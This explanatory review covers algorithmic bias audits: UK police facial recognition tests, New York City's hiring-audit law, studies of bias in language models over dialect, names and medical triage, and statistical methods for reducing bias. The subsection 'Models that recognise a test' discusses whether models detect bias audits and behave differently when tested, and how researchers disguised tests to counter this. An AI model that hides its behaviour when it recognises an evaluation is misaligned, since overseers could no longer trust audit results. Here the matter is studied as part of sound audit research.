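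The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the program that British police use to search the Police National Database for suspects. The laboratory reused a dataset from a 2022 test for London's Metropolitan Police. The dataset contains photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided equally among six groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a photograph in the search database and 3,914 for volunteers who did not. The false positive rate in the table is the share of the 3,914 searches that returned somebody.

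| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches found, all groups | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| False positive rate: Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

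At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people as a whole, but it differed between Black women and Black men. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the program found the right person in only 87% of searches for Black people, compared with 91% for White people and 98% for Asian people.

According to news reports, false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women. This ratio is unreliable because White women had only about one false positive in roughly 800 searches. The gap itself is clear, since the standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points. The laboratory's definition of an equitable system is more questionable. It requires only that differences between groups not be statistically significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one.

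A false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the search photograph. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if police searched for each demographic group in proportion to its arrests, and concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. The algorithm also contributes. Black women would be the subject of 1% of searches but make up 9% of the wrong top matches at a threshold of 0.7, while White men would be the subject of 69% of searches and make up 29% of those matches.

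The threshold police use in practice is not public. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the operational setting, the program finds over 99% of correct matches and wrongly includes some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's test, the program found that many only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where false positive rates differed widely.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. These figures include both correct and incorrect matches, so they do not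 show how many correct identifications the police had lost. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office.

The Home Office's main defence was that a trained operator and an investigator check every match, and that police treat matches as leads rather than evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know this, and that officers had relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but a UK parliamentary committee has since cited allegations that men from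 ethnic minorities were wrongfully arrested after face recognition errors.

The government has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in the laboratory's test, the algorithm found every correct match and made no false matches in any group, across a range of thresholds. This is a large improvement, but a test of a few hundred searches per group cannot rule out an error rate of a few in a thousand, and police run about 25,000 searches a month. Street photographs are also often worse than those in the test. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in November 2026.

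### When the law requires an audit

British police tested their system because the government chose to commission a test. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, instead requires employers to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools every year, to publish the results and to notify candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the required measure, the "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The four-fifths rule uses the same calculation, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The ratio also shares the weakness of demographic parity, because it does not measure whether the tool selected suitable people.

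When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have the top 20 scores. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet an employer that interviews only those 20 candidates will interview no women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

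Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and an employer that gives a person enough say in employment decisions can conclude that it does not. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or ignoring the law.

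In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Relying on complaints is unlikely to be enough, because applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them (Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

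## Testing language models for bias

Someone testing a language model for bias can invent cases, because the model answers almost any question, whereas an auditor of a welfare or bail tool has to work with whatever cases the organisation has recorded. The tester can change one detail, such as an applicant's name, compare the answers, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. But the results depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions, and well-designed studies of similar models have reached opposite conclusions.

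### Question benchmarks

The best-known benchmark is BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. The model reads a text about two people from different groups and answers a question about which one fits a stereotype. For example, the text might mention a Black man and a White man who have both lost their jobs, and the question might be who did not work hard enough. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no evidence, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. In the other version, the text gives the answer, which may contradict the stereotype. A model that always declined to answer would do well on the ambiguous questions and fail the rest.

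The bias score for ambiguous questions is

(1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1].

If a model answers 60% of these questions correctly and three-quarters of its wrong answers follow the stereotype, its score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A score of 0 means that its errors follow the stereotype as often as they go against it, and 1 means that it always chooses the stereotype.

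*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered 98% of the ambiguous questions correctly. Even if all its remaining answers had been stereotyped, its bias score could not have exceeded 0.02. A test that a 2023 model answered almost perfectly has little room to distinguish between current models. Developers still test for bias before releasing a model, and Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed similarly to the company's earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity.

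The BBQ benchmark mainly rewards a model for answering "can't tell" when that is one of the options, but an employer who asks a model which of two applicants to interview does not offer that option.

### Association tests

Bai and colleagues wanted a test that a model could not pass by declining to judge. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with social groups. Their version gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two group labels beside each. Suppose the labels are "Julia" and "Ben", and the list contains seven words about weddings and seven about offices. The bias score is

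(wedding words / all words given to Julia) + (office words / all words given to Ben) − 1.

If Julia receives five wedding words and two office words, and Ben receives the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A completely stereotyped answer scores 1, and an even split scores 0.

The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. This is weaker evidence of racial bias than it appears, because black and white are also colours, and English associates black with mourning and misfortune for reasons other than race. When the test used surnames instead of colour words, the bias was smaller for African and Arab names and absent for Asian and Hispanic ones.

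In a companion test of decision-making, the model writes short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommends one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. An unbiased model would recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job half the time, but GPT-4 did so more often. It was less biased when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. They suggest that post-training may explain the difference, because it relies on people's comparisons between answers, but they did not test this.

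For GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. The researchers measured this by putting the word-association and decision tasks in the same prompt, so the word list may have influenced the decision that followed. They also designed the two tasks to match, which they acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic. An association score is therefore better for choosing which decisions to investigate than for predicting how a model will treat applicants.

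### Dialect

Dialect can appear in every sentence a person writes, so an employer can't remove it from an application by deleting the name. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts in African American English and in Standard American English that never mention race, and asked about the writers. In one pair, the first writer says "I be so happy" and the second "I am so happy". Sociolinguists use the same method, called matched guise, when they ask listeners to judge speakers from recordings in different dialects.

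The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The adjectives that three older models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than the racial stereotypes found in any of the surveys of Americans that psychologists have run since 1933. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive.

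The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They were less likely to match its speakers with any occupation, especially ones that require a degree, such as psychologist or economist. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the tests with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

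Later models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models with yes-or-no questions about matched texts. On average, the models called the African American English version professional 77 percentage points less often and its writer hireable 31 points less often. The hireability gap appeared in all 19 models and was statistically significant in 14. In a separate experiment with names, the same models rated people with Black names 3 points more hireable than people with White names, and people with Arab names 8 points more hireable. An auditor who changed only the names would have concluded that these models favoured minorities.

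The gap in professional tone is partly a judgement of style, since many human editors would also call "ain't" informal. The gap in hireability is harder to defend because the texts in each pair had the same content. But Törnberg used only 35 pairs and added dialect features systematically, so the texts may contain more of these features than ordinary writing does. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of features strengthens the stereotypes.

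*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,019 real tweets in African American English and their translations into standard English. Three models rated each text from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The African American English versions received worse ratings, and the gap widened when a model was given both versions together, although other versions of Llama, one of the three models, did not show this widening consistently. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further. Hofmann and colleagues got a different result when they named the racial group, perhaps because post-training addresses race more often than dialect.

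The problem also occurs outside American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models linked dialect speakers to traits such as "uneducated", and that larger models in the same family were more biased. The effect depends on the question. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), a small test of three models, the dialect made almost no difference to whether models judged a speaker likely to get into trouble, but it led them, especially Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2, to infer that the speaker had little education.

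One possible cause is a lack of training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often give higher scores to standard English.

### Names on job applications

Economists developed correspondence audits to study human employers. They send out applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compare the responses. In a well-known 2004 American experiment, applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with Black-sounding names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues review the later evidence in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026). More than 140 studies in 30 countries found widespread discrimination that had changed little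 over time. In one experiment with over 83,000 applications to large American companies, distinctively Black names reduced the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan repeated that experiment with 14 language models in place of employers. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job advertisements, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

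GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in most pairs. It accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap in callbacks is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would have split about equally, and chance would almost never produce a difference this large.

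Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap between Black and White names. Two of the nine gaps were no longer significant under a stricter test that accounts for the number of models. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

A preference for Black applicants is still a preference based on race, as the paper emphasises. In the most extreme case, the preference changed the outcome for about 3% of applicants.

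### Does the format of the question matter?

Earlier in 2026, Martin Lukk had proposed an explanation for the conflicting results of such audits. In his test of charitable aid, models favoured some minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised others when they ranked requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) investigated whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

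Researchers sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated an application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, or ranked it among four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants compared with White ones, and women compared with men). None of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. For example, the callback rate in hiring was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White ones, which was within the margin of error.

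To find the smallest bias their test could detect, the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They also collected more hiring data, which ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions. The largest penalty in the charity test was 0.067 positions, and the lending and triage data were not precise enough to rule out one that large.

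There was weak evidence of a preference for Black applicants in hiring. Their ratings averaged 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the difference in the charity test, and were higher in four of the five models. The difference would have been statistically significant if it had been the only comparison.

The order in which applicants were listed had a larger estimated effect than their names, although the data cannot establish which effect is really larger. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions. In comparable units, the effect of order was 0.094 and the largest difference between groups was 0.049. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found that the order of two CVs significantly affected which one a model chose. They tested names associated with race, ethnicity and Indian castes, and found little or no bias in four models. An employer that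 lists applicants alphabetically could therefore disadvantage some people because of their place in the alphabet, possibly more than because of their race.

### Models that recognise a test

Four CVs that are identical except for names from four racial groups look like an experiment. When Vohra and Ravikiran later showed models their own requests and asked what each was for, the models described 89% of these obvious tests as checks for fairness or bias. The models had also ranked all four applicants equally every time. This could mean that a model hides its preferences when it notices a test, in which case passing an audit would be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

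But the models also ranked all applicants equally when the CVs differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they described 89% of those requests as bias tests too. The equal rankings may reflect equal qualifications, especially since the instructions permitted ties. The models gave their explanations in a separate session, so the explanations do not show what affected the original decisions.

To disguise the test, the researchers gave applicants different qualifications and balanced these across groups, so that the effect of a name appeared only over many requests. Models then identified 2% of requests as bias tests. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, models identified 70% as bias tests, but they did the same for 74% of similar requests with no racial contrast. Listing "a test of fairness" as an option had evidently suggested the answer. Disguised tests are therefore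 feasible, and they are safer to rely on than tests that use identical CVs.

### Why the audits disagree

The table compares four audits that tested how models respond to job applicants.

| Study | Signal of group | What the model did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Name | Accepted or rejected one applicant | Later models favoured Black names or had no clear gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rated, accepted or ranked applicants | No significant gap after correction |
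| Törnberg | Name or dialect | Answered yes-or-no questions about a text | Minority names favoured for hireability, dialect penalised |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns and descriptions | Estimated a salary | Higher estimates for men |

Studies disagree partly because they measure different outputs. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model estimated average salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men, whether its instructions described it as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. A model could therefore favour women for interviews and still recommend paying them less.

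Results also depend on how a test signals group membership. The male CVs described candidates with words such as "decisive" and the female ones with words such as "empathetic". A further test on 300 CVs varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Names alone are a weak signal. A model may not associate a name with the group the tester intended, and names also suggest social class. Dialect and explicit labels are stronger signals, which may be why they tend to produce larger gaps.

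Forcing a model to choose between candidates can produce differences that would not appear if it could rank them equally. Bai and colleagues made models give one candidate the better job, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Vohra and Ravikiran found no ranking penalty, but one could still appear in systems that must put every applicant in a strict order, as an employer with one vacancy eventually has to.

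The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models on pairs of advertisements for the same job. One version welcomed under-represented groups, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The second version substantially lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The researchers stated each candidate's race outright, which few CVs do, and found that this label was the main cause of the differences.

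Models also change between generations, as the differences between GPT-3.5 and its successors show. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models than most other audits did, so the smaller gaps they found may reflect improvements in the models as well as a different method.

Some disagreements probably come from mistakes. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. A scheduling error had given Black names weaker applications on average. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was 0.01 points. They found the error only because they checked how qualifications were distributed between groups, which any audit that samples from a larger set of applications needs to do.

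### Medical advice

In a medical audit published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real, and added labels for 31 social groups without changing the clinical details. Models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the clinical details justified. They also recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as having high incomes.

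Some of these labels could reasonably affect care, since a homeless patient may have nowhere to recover, but that would not explain why income should determine who gets a scan. The findings are also relevant to non-maleficence, because an unnecessary invasive procedure injures the patient.

In the triage part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran found practically no difference between the ratings of patients with Black and White names. This is compatible with the result of Omar and colleagues, because the studies used different methods. Omar and colleagues stated the patient's group, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran only hinted at it through names and used newer models and far fewer cases. Neither study followed real patients whose doctors had used a model's advice.

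### Rejection by every employer

An applicant whom one employer misjudges can usually apply to another, but if many employers use similar models, the others may make the same mistake. Bone and colleagues also measured this risk when they compared ten open models of up to 35 billion parameters before and after post-training.

For each of 760 vacancies, ten models each chose between two applicants. The researchers varied whether one applicant was Black or White, male or female, and younger (22 to 35) or older (45 to 58), which gave eight identities. They signalled age by graduation year. Each model made every choice 20 times, and the researchers counted an applicant as rejected by a model that chose them less than half the time. They called an applicant "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models rejected them.

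If each model's decision had been a coin toss, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded (11 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten results). The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

Most of this increase came from greater agreement about qualifications. After post-training, skills and job history explained more of the models' choices, so weaker applicants lost more consistently. That is not necessarily unfair, and employers would consider it an improvement. But the models also agreed more about things that should not count, such as age. Callbacks for older applicants fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, with drops in eight of the ten models. Afterwards, 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Exclusion rates for the eight identities ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

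The researchers traced the age effect through successive versions of one model, Olmo. Its penalty for older applicants grew from 5 to 10 percentage points when the developer trained it on example answers, and the penalty hardly changed in later stages. Training on example answers also produced the largest improvement in how well the model matched applicants' skills to the job.

Age is harder to isolate than race. A 55-year-old with the same job title and skills as a 30-year-old has taken longer to get there, and an employer might count this against the older candidate. The models may have learned that reasoning, which would still disadvantage older people but would not be simple hostility to age.

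The experiment probably overstates how often one person would be rejected everywhere, because all ten models compared the same applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy. Real applicants apply for different jobs and face different competitors, and employers use different instructions, which might make their models' decisions less alike. On the other hand, the ten models came from ten companies, while real employers may all buy the same product. Human discrimination varies greatly between employers, so a shared model could expose applicants to the same disadvantage at every employer that uses it. An audit of a single model cannot detect this, and Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators compare the decisions of different employers.

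### From the laboratory to a real product

All these hiring audits tested models rather than the products that employers buy. A commercial product may remove names, extract skills with other software, add its own instructions and pass only the highest scores to a recruiter. Each step could reduce or increase a gap between groups. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which adding realistic details to the prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Short, artificial prompts may therefore miss bias that appears in use.

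A recruiter who reviews a model's recommendations will not necessarily correct their bias. In an experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe, 528 people screened CVs using simulated AI recommendations that favoured some races. The participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

Bias may also develop after an audit if a system learns from its own decisions, as in the feedback loops of predictive policing. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that language models can acquire new biases through exploration, which a test of isolated decisions would miss.

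Researchers could get stronger evidence by randomly changing the names on applications to employers that use these products, as economists have done with human recruiters. The lawsuit against the software company Workday, covered in a later section, concerns a deployed system, but its allegations do not measure bias. The audits that New York City requires can use data on real applicants, but they do not account for differences in qualifications.

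## Reducing bias in prediction systems

An organisation that finds bias in a prediction system can change the training data, the training process or the way it turns scores into decisions. The suitable option depends on its chosen definition of fairness and on whether it is allowed to consider people's protected traits when making decisions about them.

### Before training: reweighing the records

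If past decisions favoured one group, a developer can give some records more influence than others. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques*, proposed a method called reweighing, which gives each record the weight

*W* = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome).

The numerator is the share of records that would combine this group with this outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually does. Combinations that are rarer than expected therefore count for more, and those that are more common than expected count for less.

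Their example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women.

| | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Accepted men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 |

After weighting, the two accepted women count as three people and the three rejected women as two. The accepted men also count as three people and the rejected men as two, so both sexes have a 60% acceptance rate in the data the model learns from.

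Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels, which they called massaging. A preliminary model ranks the applicants, and the developer then relabels the highest-ranked rejected woman as accepted and the lowest-ranked accepted man as rejected, repeating this until men and women have equal acceptance rates. One swap is enough in this example. Reweighing is less intrusive because it doesn't change any labels. If the training software can't handle weights, the developer can duplicate some records and drop others for a similar effect.

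One test of methods for reducing bias used American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary decision tree predicted a high income for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women, and removing sex from the data left the gap at 16.7 points. Duplicating and dropping borderline records reduced the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from about 86% to 84%.

Reweighing is meant to produce demographic parity, so it makes most sense when the developer believes that unfair decisions caused the gap between groups in the records. If the groups really differ in the outcome, the weights remove true information. Reweighing also balances only the training data, so the model can still select the groups at different rates, especially if the people it later assesses differ from those in the records.

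### During training: a game with penalties

Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the fewest errors. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, add a fairness requirement and treat training as a game between two players, both of them parts of a computer program. The learner chooses a model and pays for its errors, plus a penalty for each breach of the requirement. The other player sets the penalties so as to make the learner pay as much as possible. The learner's total cost is

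error rate + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *λ<sub>k</sub>* × (violation of condition *k* − permitted violation),

where *λ<sub>k</sub>* is the penalty for condition *k*. The game proceeds in rounds:

1. The learner trains the model that costs least under the current penalties.
2. The second player measures how far this model violates each condition, and shifts the penalties towards the conditions it violates most.
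3. The learner trains a new model under the new penalties.
4. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount by departing from its average choice so far.

The resulting system is a mixture of the models from all the rounds, and it picks one of them at random for each decision.

The penalties change the loss for flagging people. Suppose two groups are the same size, a mistake has a loss of 1, and the model flags group A too often for demographic parity. The penalties might add 0.2 to the loss for flagging a member of group A and subtract 0.2 for a member of group B. If a member of group A has probability *p* of the outcome, the average loss is 1 − *p* + 0.2 for flagging them and *p* for not flagging them. Flagging therefore has the lower loss only if *p* is above 0.6, and the same calculation for group B gives 0.4. A model that is given people's group will apply these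 two thresholds, while one that isn't has to approximate them using other features.

The method works with most training software and with many criteria, including equalized odds. It does not cover calibration or equal positive predictive value, because those criteria concern the people who receive a particular score or flag, and who those people are changes with the model. Developers need to know people's group during training but not when they use the system, a practical advantage over adjusting thresholds by group.

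A system that uses chance is harder to defend to the people affected, since two identical applicants can get different decisions. A developer can instead search for a single good model and accept slightly lower accuracy or a small violation of the fairness constraint. The mathematical guarantee is weaker for small groups. In most cases the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so it is ten times as large for a group with 100 records as for one with 10,000.

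### After training: thresholds and patches

The method of Hardt and colleagues changes only the thresholds, not the model. The developer works out each group's error rates at every possible threshold, then looks for a pair of thresholds at which the rates match. For equal opportunity, the thresholds must miss the same share of people with the outcome in each group. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates to match. Often no pair of thresholds achieves both, so the developer has to decide some cases by lottery.

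*Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) discusses the ethics of group thresholds and randomised thresholds separately, and the two are open to different objections. Group thresholds can treat people with equal scores differently because of their group, whereas randomised thresholds can treat them differently even within the same group.

Group thresholds can also favour the wrong group if the developer picks an unsuitable criterion. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) considers thresholds that equalise positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct. At a common threshold, this share tends to be higher for a group with a higher base rate, because more of its members have very high scores. The developer can equalise the shares by raising the threshold for the group with the lower base rate. In lending, this would hold a disadvantaged group to a higher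 standard. On the COMPAS data, where a flag counts against the defendant, it produced a more lenient rule for White defendants.

Multicalibration, the requirement that scores be right on average within many overlapping groups, needs a different kind of correction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve it by repeatedly patching the scores:

1. Start with any set of scores.
2. Search for a group in which the people with a certain score have the outcome noticeably more or less often than the score implies.
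3. Move those people's scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such group.

In the earlier example of a lender that scored everyone in a poor community 0.3, the first patch raises the 250 people with steady jobs to 0.9, and the second lowers the other 750 to 0.1. The sum of the squared differences between scores and outcomes falls from 210 to 120 and then to 90. When groups overlap, a patch can make an earlier group's scores inaccurate again, but the process still ends because every patch reduces this sum by at least a minimum amount, and the sum can't fall below zero.

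Computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the data needed grows much more slowly. By the researchers' formula, going from a thousand groups to a million doubles the data needed but multiplies the computing time by a thousand. Patching makes the scores more accurate, but it does not equalise error rates.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders proved that, for a perfect tool and two groups of equal size, each percentage point cut from the gap in flag rates lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. In the two-group example, a perfect tool's flag rates would differ by 30 points, so making them equal would lower accuracy by 15 points.

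Narrowing the gap reduces accuracy less for an imperfect tool than for a perfect one. A perfect tool loses 0.5 points of accuracy for each point off the gap. If a tool is right 80% of the time and the developer changes its decisions at random, the loss is 0.3 points, because some of the changes correct errors. The loss is smaller still if the developer changes the least certain decisions first.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with reweighing, relabelling and group thresholds on four datasets: American incomes, COMPAS, law students' bar exam results and Dutch occupations. Almost all the methods greatly reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where the error rate rose the most in relative terms. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Group thresholds brought disparities close to zero but sometimes made more errors than Agarwal and colleagues'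 method did at a similar level of fairness. Their method matched or beat the others, although they ran the comparison themselves.

Such comparisons usually don't limit how many people each method can select, but a hospital or university has a fixed number of places. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) held the number of selections constant and found that making predictions fairer usually reduced performance most when that number was close to what an unconstrained model would select. The loss was usually smaller when the organisation could select very few people or nearly everybody. If it can select nearly everybody, a reasonably good tool will already have included most of the people with the outcome, whichever group they belong to. When it could select very few, however, the share of correct selections sometimes changed sharply, even when overall accuracy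 hardly changed.

They also tested a range of standard methods on the American income data and found that fairness varied widely as they moved the threshold away from its default. Showing that a model is fair at one threshold is therefore little evidence that it will stay fair after an employer or a hospital adjusts the threshold to fit its budget.

The researchers measured all these costs against recorded outcomes, so biased records can exaggerate them, as they did in Anthis and Veitch's experiment.

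### Levelling down

A developer can also make error rates equal by treating one group worse. The tool in the two-group example catches 80% of the people with the outcome in both groups, but its false positive rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. To equalize the odds, a developer could change only group B's results, randomly clearing 4% of the people the tool flags and randomly flagging 16% of those it doesn't. The tool would still catch 80% of the people with the outcome in group B, but its false positive rate there would rise to 20%. As a result, 120 more people in group B would face a needless investigation, and nothing would improve for group A.

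Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that fairness methods often level down, making groups more equal by making some worse off. Systems are usually trained to make as few errors as possible while keeping some harm equal across groups, whether by reducing the harm in one group or increasing it in another. Goethals and colleagues, who include Mittelstadt and Russell, give the example of cancer detection, where enforcing equal opportunity will often cause doctors to miss more cancers in some groups than they otherwise would.

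Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose "levelling up" instead, which limits the harm to each group rather than requiring equality between groups. For example, a hospital might require a screening tool to detect at least 90% of cancers in each group. In the two-group example, a 10% limit on the false positive rate would not affect group B, but the developer would have to halve the rate in group A. The crudest way is to clear half of group A's flags at random, which would spare 50 people a wrongful flag but miss another 200 people with the outcome. Those missed cases do real harm, but the organisation bears much of it, and nobody is wrongly flagged just to make the groups' rates equal.

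Somebody has to choose the limit on harm, and zero is rarely sensible. A hospital could avoid missing any cancers by testing everyone, but unnecessary tests frighten patients and occasionally kill them. Goethals and colleagues add that there may not be enough resources to test everyone. They proved that if an organisation can select only a fixed number of people and gives priority to the worst-off group, harm ends up equal in every group. This happens because, as long as one group suffers more, the organisation can reduce the greatest harm by moving places to that group from another. Moving places leaves one group worse off but benefits another, so it isn't levelling down. Leaving places empty to equalise the rates would be levelling down, because no group would gain.

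Borrowing a principle from a different theory of justice does not necessarily prevent levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers rules that equalise the share of each group that reaches a decent minimum. A system can satisfy such a rule by lowering that share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group, set at how the group would have fared without any fairness requirement. This makes levelling down impossible. However, a strict baseline also prevents a hospital from moving appointments from an over-served group to an under-served one, which many people would consider the whole purpose of a fairness rule.

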